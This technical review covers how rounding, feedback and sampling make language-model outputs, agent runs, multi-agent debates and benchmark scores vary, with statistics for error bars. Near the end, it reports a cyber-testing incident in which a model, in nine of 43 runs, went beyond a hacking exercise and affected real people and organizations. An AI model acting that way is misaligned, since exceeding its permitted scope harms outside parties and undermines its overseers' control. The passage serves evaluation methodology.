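Reasoning models are especially sensitive to rounding errors because they write out a long chain of thought before answering and because, as Yuan and colleagues found, their top two candidates for the next token are often almost equally probable. Choosing tokens at random with a fixed seed does not avoid the problem, because the same random number can select a different token once rounding has shifted the probabilities.

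### How much the answers change

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 hardware settings, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 settings on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Answer length, BF16 (tokens) |
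|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is nearly three problems. The same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points on MATH500, although typical answer length still varied by 2,774 tokens. Many individual answers changed, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out over 500 problems.

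Changing the number format can have a similar effect. Du and colleagues tested six models with up to 7 billion weights, and between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts produced different texts in BF16 and FP16. On maths problems, 19 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct switched between right and wrong. Most of these changes can cancel out in the overall score, as with repeated training runs.

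The same model's programs were much more consistent. The BF16 and FP16 versions produced identical tokens on only 26.2 per cent of a set of coding problems, but on 97.6 per cent both passed the tests or both failed. The model solves about half of these problems, so this agreement did not come from failing them all. Programs can differ in their comments or variable names and still do the same thing, whereas one wrong number in a chain of arithmetic usually makes the answer wrong. Du and colleagues used bare prompts without the models' usual chat formatting, so the rates could differ in ordinary use.

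Comparing tokens therefore exaggerates how much rounding changes the results, and comparing average scores understates it. To check whether a particular decision is stable, a tester has to compare that decision across runs.

### Tokens that change the course of an answer

Some flips only swap one synonym for another, while others change the line of reasoning that follows. Researchers call the tokens with the largest effects on the rest of the text forking tokens or pivot tokens. To look for these tokens, Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-Think with Confidence*, let a model write up to 2,048 tokens with greedy decoding and found the position where it was least confident about the next token. They then sampled 32 continuations from that position and took a majority vote on the answer.

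The method used up to 30 per cent fewer tokens than sampling 32 complete answers from the beginning, usually with similar accuracy. Accuracy rose from 80.1 to 81.8 per cent for Qwen3-8B on AIME'24, but fell from 66.9 to 62.1 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on graduate-level science questions. Some of the reduction in tokens comes from writing the text before the fork once instead of 32 times, so it does not prove that the chosen positions are special. The results do show that answers can still vary usefully after a shared beginning.

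A token can also influence text generated much later. Reasoning models tend to open with one of a few words, and Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Opening* that answers beginning with "Okay" or "Alright" are much longer than those beginning with "To" or "First". To separate the effect of the opening word from the effect of the text after it, they took the first 200 tokens of an existing answer, changed only the first token and let the model continue.

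In a model with 1.5 billion weights, answers that opened with "Okay" or "Alright" continued for an average of 1,461 more tokens of reasoning. Changing the opening to "To" cut this to 419, but accuracy fell only from 88.6 to 86.3 per cent. Replacing a short opening with "Okay" raised the remaining length from 48 to 510 tokens and accuracy from 74.1 to 75.4 per cent. In a model with 7 billion weights, the same replacement raised the average length only from 43 to 75 tokens.

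Liu and colleagues then compared the model's next-token probabilities under two different openings, with all other tokens held fixed. The 10 per cent of positions with the largest differences accounted for 69 to 82 per cent of the total difference. When they stopped the model from attending to the first token at the most sensitive positions, the difference in output length between the two openings shrank by 51 to 96 per cent. So a changed token could still make two runs diverge later, even if they produced the same words for a while after the flip.

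Liu and colleagues swapped the openings deliberately and sampled the continuations at random, so their results do not measure how often rounding changes an opening. They do show that such a change can have a consistent effect. Starting with "Okay" makes a long answer more likely, although the first word is not enough to predict exactly what the model will write.

### Whether ordinary generation is chaotic

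*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) points out that greedy decoding cannot be chaotic, on a strict definition, if the model sees only a fixed number of recent tokens. The number of possible contexts is then finite, so one must eventually recur, and the text repeats from that point on. This argument has little practical force, because the logistic map, a standard example of chaos, must also eventually repeat on any real computer. For a model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a window of 3,096, the number of possible contexts has about 16,000 digits. The practical question is whether small differences grow exponentially over the length of a normal answer.

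Jaca and colleagues argue that generation is chaotic. They made tiny random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt, let the small reasoning model from their layer-by-layer measurements continue with greedy decoding, and measured how far its hidden states moved from those of the original run. In about 90 per cent of pairs, both runs at first wrote the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states stayed small or shrank. Then one token differed, and the distance quickly rose to its maximum. Jaca and colleagues also marked the times at which a run returned close to one of its earlier states, and the patterns resembled those of the Lorenz system.

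The main difficulty is that the distance did not grow exponentially. Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that exponential curves fitted the data poorly, and propose the first-divergence step as a more robust measure of how chaotic the model is. But a system can have a first-divergence step without being chaotic. Two digital clocks set one second apart usually show the same minute and differ briefly each time the minute changes, although the gap between them never grows.

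Another of their experiments seems to count against steady growth. They restricted attention to a window of recent tokens and varied its size. With a very small window, the texts diverged almost at once, and with a large one they diverged after a delay. At intermediate sizes they never diverged, because the displaced prompt dropped out of the window before any token had changed. In a chaotic system, the difference would have kept growing without the prompt. Here it apparently faded, which suggests that the prompt had been adding the same small difference at every step until two candidate tokens were nearly tied. Jaca and colleagues instead interpret the result as evidence that attention carries chaotic growth forward.

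Jaca and colleagues say that a displacement must exceed the FP16 rounding limit, which they put at about 0.0005, but they used 0.00035 and 0.0004. These displacements may still have had an effect, because that limit applies to values between 0.5 and 1, and FP16 represents smaller numbers more finely. At this size, however, the growth of the displacement is hard to distinguish from ordinary rounding noise. All of the text experiments also used one small model.

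*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) uses "chaos" for something that happens within a single forward pass. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues moved the input of Llama-3.1-8B in extremely small steps and recorded the final hidden state in FP32. Most steps changed nothing, but a few produced a jump, so the median slope was zero while the mean was in the millions. Even a small jump can give a slope this large, since a jump of 0.0001 over a step of 0.0000000001 is a slope of a million.

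Islam and colleagues distinguish three regimes by displacement size. The smallest displacements are rounded away. Slightly larger ones trigger rounding errors whose effects depend little on the direction of the displacement. Still larger ones produce the response that the Jacobian predicts. More precise number formats move these regimes to smaller displacements but do not remove them.

Islam and colleagues adjusted an input until the two leading tokens were almost tied. Displacements of up to 0.00000001 then made the top token alternate erratically. On a fine grid of such displacements, about 16 per cent of neighbouring points had different top tokens. Away from a tie, the jumps in the hidden state hardly changed the logit margin.

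Averaging removed most of the erratic behaviour. A single estimate of the stretching along one direction was above 900, although the model's largest singular value at that input was 615. After averaging over 100 slightly different inputs, the estimate was about 600. Rounding therefore adds irregular variation to a network that otherwise responds smoothly. This variation explains how a tiny difference can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, but it doesn't show whether differences grow exponentially from one token to the next.

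Farid states that nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent of ordinary text generation. A table in the same paper lists Jaca and colleagues' work as a measurement of diverging texts, which is consistent with that claim because texts can diverge without a well-defined exponential rate. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports positive exponents, between 0.11 and 0.42, for a system that feeds back a blend of possible tokens instead of choosing one.

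The results for different number formats indirectly test whether rounding errors grow exponentially or stay small. BF16 keeps 8 significant binary digits and FP32 keeps 24. If errors grew exponentially, each token would lose the same number of accurate digits on average, as in the doubling map, so FP32 runs would produce matching text for about three times as long as BF16 runs. If errors stayed small and mattered only when two tokens were nearly tied, FP32's 16 extra digits would make the errors 65,536 times smaller and changes in the chosen token rarer by roughly the same factor.

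On AIME'24, the lengths of the reasoning models' answers varied by more than 9,000 tokens in BF16 and not at all in FP32. Exponential growth could explain this only if the BF16 texts had stayed identical for at least a third of their length. The Feynman answers mostly diverged within 1,000 tokens, which is far less than a third of an answer many thousands of tokens long, though they came from a different model. The simple threshold account isn't exact either. On MATH500, the answer lengths of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still varied by 139 tokens in FP32, so flips were more common than a 65,536-fold reduction would allow.

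On present evidence, ordinary generation is highly sensitive, but nobody has shown that it is chaotic in the sense of having a positive Lyapunov exponent. A series of close decisions, each with some chance of flipping, describes the measurements better. Researchers could test this by repeating Jaca and colleagues' experiment in high precision with displacements of many sizes. Making the displacement ten times smaller would delay the first divergence by a fixed number of tokens in a chaotic system, but would make the average delay about ten times as long if close decisions are the cause.

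### What deterministic inference repairs

Deterministic inference means running a model so that the same input always gives exactly the same output. Thinking Machines achieved this on a single server by fixing the order of every sum. In attention, for example, the standard software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250, but into a different number of groups when the server is busier. The new routines always use groups of 256, with the remainder in the last group.

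Making the output deterministic slows the server. In a test with 1,000 requests to an 8-billion-parameter model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the best deterministic version took 42. Thinking Machines had not yet put much effort into speed, so later versions could be faster. The guarantee of identical output applies only to one combination of hardware and software, since another type of processor or a software update can change the rounding.

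Higher precision makes flips rarer across different machines but does not rule them out. Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 to save memory and converts them to FP32 to calculate. Du and colleagues tested a fix that needs less computation, for models that run in BF16 on one machine and FP16 on another. Whenever the margin fell below 0.001, they recomputed the last matrix multiplication in FP32. This raised the share of identical texts by 12 to 36 percentage points on most of the models they tested, depending on the model and processor, and added less than 4 per cent to the running time. Recomputing the logits of only the two leading tokens worked as well as recomputing all of them.

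More precision in other parts of the network did not necessarily help. When Du and colleagues extended the FP32 calculation to earlier layers, the share of identical texts fell from 63 to 44 per cent. The fix also stopped working when the server handled eight or more requests together, because errors from earlier layers then dominated.

Exact reproducibility is useful for finding software faults and for checking a record of what a model wrote. It can also help with training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, but the program that generates the answers often rounds differently from the program that updates the weights. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, training collapsed partway through when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training ran smoothly when both programs gave identical results, and also when the team kept the mismatch but applied a standard statistical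 correction.

Deterministic inference makes a single run more predictable, but the model remains just as sensitive. The close decisions are still there, and the server resolves each one the same way every time. It could write "New York City" in every run, although only 8 of the original 1,000 runs did. A developer who tests a model on AIME'24 with deterministic software will get the same score on every repetition, but a different processor might have given a score two or three problems higher. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend sampling several answers per question and reporting the average with error bars, or using FP32 if there is only enough computing time for one greedy run.

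A deterministic server gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, but a small change to the prompt can still change the answer. Adding a comma shifts all the logits, usually by far more than a rounding error does, and can reverse any close choice between tokens.

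## When outputs are fed back: repetition, chaos and agents

A language model reads its own output, so one changed token can make two texts diverge further as they continue. The same feedback can also make the output settle into repetition. After writing the same sentence three times, a model assigns a high probability to writing it again, and under greedy decoding it may repeat the sentence until the program stops it.

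### Repetition loops

Suppose a model is repeating a passage. At some position, the next token of the passage leads a rival token by a logit gap Δ. At sampling temperature T, the softmax makes the rival exp(−Δ/T) times as probable as the leader. Every rival offers a way out of the loop, but at low temperature only those with the smallest gap matter. The chance of leaving the loop during one cycle is then about

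m·exp(−Δ/T),

where Δ is the smallest gap in the cycle and m is the number of rivals with that gap. With one such rival and a gap of 3, the chance is about 5 per cent at T = 1 and 0.25 per cent at T = 0.5. Farid notes that this is the Arrhenius law for the rate of a chemical reaction, with the logit gap in place of the energy barrier.

The gap grows as the loop continues, because each repetition adds another copy of the passage to the context. Farid measured this in two small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Under greedy decoding, each model fell into a loop within 320 tokens on 37 of 40 prompts. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. Most gaps levelled off, typically at about 4.2.

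Once the gap has levelled off, the chance of still being in the loop after N cycles is about exp(−N·m·exp(−Δ/T)). Setting this to one half and solving for T gives

T = Δ / ln(mN / ln 2).

The temperature needed to escape therefore falls as 1/ln N. In GPT-2, the median temperature at which half of the runs would escape was 0.67 for a single cycle and 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. The formula fits the shape of the decline well, but with the typical gap of 4.2 and a single rival, it gives 0.58 rather than 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. Real loops are easier to escape, probably because they have many possible exits and the gap is smaller in the early cycles.

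A loop is an attractor for the recent tokens, and small disturbances rarely break it. Du and colleagues measured that rounding in TinyLlama changed the gap between two logits by about 0.04, a hundredth of the gap in an established loop. Looping text is therefore easy to predict, though undesirable.

Raising the temperature ends exact loops but soon makes the text incoherent. By Farid's automatic measures, 82 per cent of GPT-2's texts were coherent at a temperature of 0.8, compared with fewer than 25 per cent at 0.6 and at 0.9. Farid also tried raising the temperature only after a loop had started. At a starting temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of texts with exact loops from 68 to 6 per cent, but 94 per cent of texts were still repetitive because the repeated passage remained in the context.

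A model can also get stuck without repeating itself word for word. Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, 18 maths problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens per problem. At T = 0.2 it never entered an exact loop, but it kept rewording the same step and ran out of tokens on 13 problems. It answered 28 per cent correctly at T = 0.2 and 61 per cent at T = 0.6, but with so few problems this difference could be due to chance.

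### Feeding back an average instead of a token

The strongest evidence of chaos in trained language models comes from an unusual kind of feedback. A model represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. Normally the program chooses one token and gives the model that token's embedding. Jones, in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, instead fed back the average of all the embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

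F(x) = Σₜ pₜ(x)·eₜ.

Here x is the vector the model reads after a fixed prompt, pₜ(x) is the probability it then gives token t, and eₜ is that token's embedding. Each new vector replaces the previous one, so the state always has the same size (896 numbers in the smallest model) and the rule never changes. F is therefore an iterated map in the strict sense, which ordinary generation is not. F is also smooth in most of the models, whereas in ordinary text the jumps between tokens kept Jaca and colleagues from robustly estimating the Lyapunov exponent.

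The derivative of this map is a product of three factors:

DF = (1/T)·C·J.

J is the network's Jacobian from the input vector to the final hidden state. C is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's probabilities, and it is large when the model spreads probability across several tokens with very different embeddings. In models with separate input and output embeddings, C combines the two. The factor 1/T is the inverse temperature.

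The roles of C and T are easiest to see with two competing tokens, with probabilities p and 1 − p. If the network shifts the gap between their logits by a small amount s, then p changes by s·p(1 − p)/T, and the average embedding moves by that fraction of the distance between the two tokens' embeddings. For a gap of Δ = 2, the factor p(1 − p)/T is 0.025 at T = 10, 0.105 at T = 1 and 0.0002 at T = 0.2. At high temperature, dividing by T makes the effect of any small logit shift small. At low temperature, one token has nearly all the probability, and the factor shrinks roughly as exp(−Δ/T), as does the chance of escaping from a loop.

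Chaos should therefore appear at intermediate temperatures, and in four long scans Jones found it only between about 0.63 and 1.9. The study covered fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14. Jones also produced chaos by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. This worked over a broad range of settings in Llama-3.3-70B but only in a narrow band in Qwen2.5-72B. Random vectors worked at least as well as one built from philosophical sentences, so the vector did not need to be meaningful.

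The route to chaos was the same as in the logistic map. As the map's parameter r increases, a cycle of two values becomes a cycle of four, then eight, and each interval between doublings is shorter than the one before by a factor that approaches 4.6692. Jones followed a three-step cycle in Qwen2.5-0.5B through nine doublings, and the last ratio between intervals was 4.6688.

Jones labelled a setting chaotic if the measured exponent was positive and the state did not repeat during the test. In longer runs of 192 randomly chosen settings with this label, 143 stayed irregular for 100,000 steps and the rest eventually settled into a cycle. This is much stronger evidence of chaos than anyone has for ordinary text, though it is not a mathematical proof. The largest exponents in the unsteered models with 7 and 8 billion weights were between 0.30 and 0.88 per step. The horizon formula also applies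 here, and it gives roughly 15 to 50 steps for an error of one millionth to reach full size.

The text can look like a repetition loop while the state is chaotic. In 65 of 182 chaotic settings along one line of temperatures, the sequence of most probable tokens repeated exactly for all 2,000 steps, although the underlying probabilities never repeated.

### Which loops a server can reproduce

Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops of the smallest model twice, changing only how the computer grouped the calculations into batches, which slightly changed the rounding. Even with 64-bit arithmetic, the text differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops, but in only 7 of the periodic ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the step predicted from their Lyapunov exponents. When Jones kept all matrix shapes fixed, every rerun was identical to the last bit.

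Whether a rounding error matters therefore depends on the regime as well as the hardware. In Llama-3.3-70B, likewise, all 24 chaotic loops separated and none of the 24 periodic ones did. The contrast disappeared with the coarser rounding of BF16, where even the periodic loops separated within a step or two.

These results do not carry over to ordinary text generation, and Jones does not claim that sampled text is chaotic in this sense. A check on multiplication problems also found no link between chaos in the averaged loop and wrong answers in ordinary use after adjusting for problem difficulty. Before that adjustment, accuracy was 7.1 points lower on prompts with chaotic loops.

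Averaged feedback is used in practice in Soft Thinking, a method that lets a model reason with mixtures of tokens. When a 7-billion-parameter model used this method on 256 maths problems, changing the batch size altered 21 per cent of its answers, compared with 2.3 per cent under ordinary greedy decoding. Averaging may not be the main reason, because changing the batch size still altered 17.6 per cent of the answers when the same procedure fed back only the top token. The procedure also solved less than a third of the problems, while ordinary decoding solved 89 per cent.

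In three reasoning models, nearly all the answers that changed between batch layouts came from problems on which the model had run out of tokens. Among problems the model finished under both layouts, 3 of 480 Soft Thinking answers changed, and none of 477 answers from ordinary sampling did. The finished problems were probably easier, which may explain part of the difference.

### How much agent runs vary

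An agent is a language model set up to take actions, such as running code, searching a database or clicking through a website. The result of each action goes back into the context, so one changed token can lead to a different action, which can return different information.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured the variation between agent runs, using 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used, and their standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

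As with repeated training runs, agent runs with similar scores can differ on many individual tasks. If an agent solves a task with probability p, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). If the results vary independently across tasks, the variance of the score is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the number of tasks. A standard deviation of 0.015 over 500 tasks means that p(1 − p) averages 0.1125, so two runs disagree on about 22 per cent of the tasks, or roughly 110.

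Other systems vary much less. *MemCode* (2026) describes a system that writes notes on long conversations and later answers questions from them. Six runs at temperature zero scored within 0.84 points of one another on 1,540 questions. If the standard deviation was about 0.33 points, which is typical for six results with that range, two runs would disagree on about 3 per cent of the questions. Runs are also less able to diverge on this task, because the system's answers do not change the environment it works in.

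Results tend to vary most between runs when a task has many points where an agent can take a different path. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), agents did office work in real business software, and their results varied most on complex tasks involving several applications. On one such task, the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. The cause may be an early choice, such as which application to open first.

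Some of the variation comes from the tools. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that a small difference in a tool's output can split two runs even when the model is deterministic. To isolate the model's contribution, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used simulated tools that always return the same result for the same request. It cites an earlier study in which agents took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs on the same question, and less consistent agents were more likely to fail.

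Different paths can still end at the same result. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the screens and menus of car entertainment systems. Its developers ran six tests five times each, and 25 of the 30 runs matched the most common outcome for their test. All the verdicts the agent reached on a given test were the same. The disagreements came from runs that crashed or hit a step limit, as with the reasoning models that ran out of tokens.

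Consistency also differs between models, and a consistent agent can still be wrong. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome in all three runs on 93 of 100 database tasks, compared with 78 or 79 per cent for agents using two other models. But it failed all three runs on 28 of those 93 tasks, so rerunning it would not have revealed the failures.

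### Models that talk to one another

When several models discuss a question, each one's output becomes input for the others. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five agents debate policy choices for 20 rounds. On a fully deterministic system, repeating the same debate gave an identical transcript. But rewording or reformatting the question without changing its meaning made the debates diverge and often led to a different decision.

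Committees that judged the question once, without debating it, were often less sensitive to the wording. Some of the variation therefore existed before any debate, and debate tended to amplify it. Letting the agents see only the last 3 arguments instead of 15 slowed the divergence in all four scenarios tested.

The researchers also repeated identical debates on commercial services at temperature zero. They measured the average distance between the committees' preferences and calculated the slope of its logarithm from round 3 to round 20. The table shows this slope for a question about health financing, and the change in distance it would imply over those 17 steps.

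| Committee | Slope per round | Growth over 17 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no assigned roles | 0.022 | × 1.5 |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.054 | × 2.5 |
| Different models, no assigned roles | 0.095 | × 5.0 |
| Different models, assigned roles | 0.052 | × 2.4 |

Mixing models made the debates diverge faster, but adding roles to the mixed committee slowed the divergence. All four slopes are small compared with the logistic map's 0.693 per step. Growth by a factor of 1.5 to 5 could also come from a steady drift, so a positive slope is not good evidence of exponential separation. Shimao and colleagues use the slope as a practical index and do not claim to have shown chaos.

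Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, later traced how a single changed token affects a committee. They perturbed the model's internal state at selected tokens. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials at tokens with a small logit margin, and in none of 2,560 trials at tokens with a large margin. Some of the perturbations were as large as the state itself, so these rates do not measure how often a committee would diverge in normal use.

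The researchers then let 15 of the changed debates run to the end. The wording remained different in all of them, but only three ended with a different decision. The sample was small and the researchers had selected it, so the exact proportion means little.

Groups of models can also become more uniform as they interact. According to *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), an agent's chance of adopting an opinion follows a tanh curve in the opinion of the group. A simplified version shows the consequence. Let m be the share of a large group that holds an opinion minus the share that opposes it. If the agents have no preference of their own, one round of updates gives

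m′ = tanh(βm),

where β measures the pull of the majority. A small majority is multiplied by about β each round, so it fades if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1. At β = 1.5, a group that starts split 51 to 49 ends up at about 93 to 7, and one that starts at 49 to 51 ends up at 7 to 93.

The final state is stable, since a few agents that switch sides will soon return to the majority. The system is ordered, with two attractors, and is sensitive only near the boundary between them, where predicting which side will win requires knowing the starting split very precisely. The measured tanh curves hardly changed between sampling temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, so lowering the temperature would probably not weaken the pull of the majority.

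Something similar may happen in open-ended conversations between models. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found less variety within each conversation at temperature zero than at intermediate temperatures. Yet separate conversations still differed, and for two models they differed more at temperature zero than at some higher temperatures. A conversation can therefore stay within a narrow range of subjects even though no one can predict which range it will be.

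### Longer runs and less consistent errors

If small differences accumulate, agents should become less consistent as they work for longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance error-incoherence.

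On multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions usually take longer, which could explain the trend, so the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same question. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar. This comparison removes differences between questions, but it does not prove that length causes incoherence, since whatever makes a model incoherent may also make it write more.

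A model can have high error-incoherence and still make few errors. In the programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues scored each software test as 0 or 1. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is p. A model that passes 90 per cent of the time scores 0.9 on that test, while one that always fails scores 0. Error-incoherence describes the kind of errors a model makes, so a user also needs to know the error rate.

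Larger models were not reliably more consistent in this sense. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend there was noisy. Total error fell in both cases, but on hard questions bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. All the language models in the study date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

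### When corrections outweigh growth

Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it. In a simple model, each step multiplies the existing deviation by a factor a and adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ. If a = 0.9, each step slightly corrects the deviation, and the standard deviation of the total levels off at about 2.3σ. If a = 1, there is no correction, and the standard deviation grows as the square root of the number of steps, reaching 10σ after 100 steps. If a = 1.1, each step amplifies the deviation, and the standard deviation grows exponentially, reaching about 30,000σ after 100 steps.

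Jones tested such a balance directly by connecting two copies of the averaged-feedback loop. At each step, each copy replaced a share c of its own output with the other's. The loop multiplies a small difference between the copies by exp(λ) on average, and the mixing multiplies it by 1 − 2c. The difference shrinks if the product is below 1, which requires

c > ½(1 − exp(−λ)).

For an exponent of 0.098 the threshold is about 5 per cent, and for 0.437 it is about 18 per cent. The measured growth rates followed the prediction closely. In a third case, the predicted threshold was 9 per cent, but the copies stayed together only at 12 per cent or more. Below that, the difference between them shrank to almost nothing for long periods and then suddenly grew again, perhaps because a correction that is strong enough on average can still be too weak at the most sensitive moments.

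Agents rarely have another copy of themselves to follow, but they can often test their work. Suppose an agent has a 0.5 probability of solving a programming problem on each attempt, and can reliably test whether it has succeeded. With up to five independent attempts, it succeeds 97 per cent of the time. Two such runs differ in whether they succeed about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for single attempts. The programs may still look completely different, because testing only corrects differences that affect the result.

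This works only if the test is correct and the attempts are independent. If the test accepts a particular faulty solution, more runs will stop at that solution, and the results will become more consistent but wrong more often. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, further attempts won't help.

Averaging several answers is another form of correction. Hägele and colleagues found that when they averaged E answers per question, the variance fell as 1/E while the bias stayed the same. But averaging needs several attempts from the same starting point, and an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email usually cannot return to that point. Error-incoherence also fell slightly when the models had a larger reasoning budget, perhaps because this gave them more chances to notice and correct mistakes.

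## How far evaluation results generalize

Developers test a model on a limited set of inputs to predict how it will behave on others. The result may have to hold when someone repeats the test or rewords the questions, or when the public uses the model. Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance variation between runs, but it does not make the questions more like real use.

### Repeating the same test

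Suppose a model answers each of n questions k times. Its chance of a correct answer varies between questions, and σ_b² is the variance of that chance. The answers to any one question also vary from run to run, and σ_w² (no longer the spread of a network's weights) is the average variance of this kind. If the questions are an independent random sample from a much larger pool, the average score has variance

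σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives an equivalent formula and recommends reporting its square root, the standard error, with every score.

If a test has 200 questions, and the variance between questions and the variance between runs on the same question are both 0.12, as they could be for a model that gets 60 per cent right, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with one run per question, 3.0 with two and 2.6 with ten. It never falls below 2.4, because more runs don't reduce the error from the choice of questions. Asking 2,000 different questions once each would produce as many answers as ten runs on 200 questions, but with a standard error of 1.1 points, so repetition makes most sense when good questions are scarce.

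Someone who only wants to predict a rerun on the same 200 questions can drop the first term of the formula. The remaining error is 2.4 points with one run per question and 0.8 with ten.

As with repeated training and agent runs, the average can be stable while many individual answers change. In the example, two runs would disagree on about 48 of the 200 questions, but their scores would typically differ by only about 7 questions, or 3.5 percentage points. The calculation holds whether the variation comes from random sampling, rounding errors or chaos, as long as it is independent across questions.

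One model's small lead over another can be due to chance. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, the same model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In the paper's example, two equally good models each answer a separate set of 200 questions once, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Giving both models the same questions reduces this variation, because questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other.

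Many tests contain groups of related questions, which makes the usual error bars too narrow. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points for an Anthropic model when treating the questions as independent, and 1.34 points when allowing for the groups. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Repeated answers to one question also form a group. An analyst who treated ten answers to each of 200 questions as 2,000 independent results could report an error of 1.1 points when the true figure is 2.6.

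Miller advises against using greedy decoding to remove the variation between runs, unless the developer wants to know how the model behaves with greedy decoding. Suppose that on a true-or-false test, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. With random sampling, the variance between questions, σ_b², is 1/12, and the average variance within a question, σ_w², is 1/6. Greedy decoding turns every chance above one half into 1 and every chance below it into 0, so σ_w² falls to 0 and σ_b² rises to 1/4. The total is the same as for a single random run, but further runs can no longer reduce it. Greedy decoding can also change the average score. If the chances are spread evenly between one third and 1, the model is right 67 per cent of the time with random sampling and 75 per cent with greedy decoding.

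In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against deterministic inference in general. They report that testing models on a single deterministic answer per question underestimates both what they can do and how easily they fail, and misses rare but dangerous answers. They want developers to aim for stable frequencies and stable meaning rather than identical text. But their evidence is mainly a reason to judge a model by more than one answer per question. A tester can do that on a deterministic server, for example by asking each question 100 times with different random seeds, and can then reproduce any answer that needs investigation.

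Repeated runs matter most when a behaviour appears in only some of them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. If every run had that chance of showing the behaviour, there would be a 79 per cent chance of not seeing it in a single run and a 31 per cent chance of not seeing it in five. Even with 43 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate is roughly 11 to 35 per cent.

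### Rewording the questions

A model's answer can also depend on how a question is formatted. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Sclar and colleagues changed only details such as spaces, separators and layout in prompts with a few worked examples. Accuracy varied widely between plausible formats, and a format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another.

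Part of this sensitivity came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks (standard sets of questions), using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates differed in their instructions, in the labels on the answer options and in how they asked for the answer. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, without reading a written answer. The study compared this method with having another language model judge whether the written answer matches the correct one.

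On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25 and 90 per cent under the traditional method, depending on the template. Guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent. The standard deviation between templates was 28 points with the traditional method and 0.5 points with the language-model judge. If some templates had really made the model worse at science, its written answers would have been wrong too.

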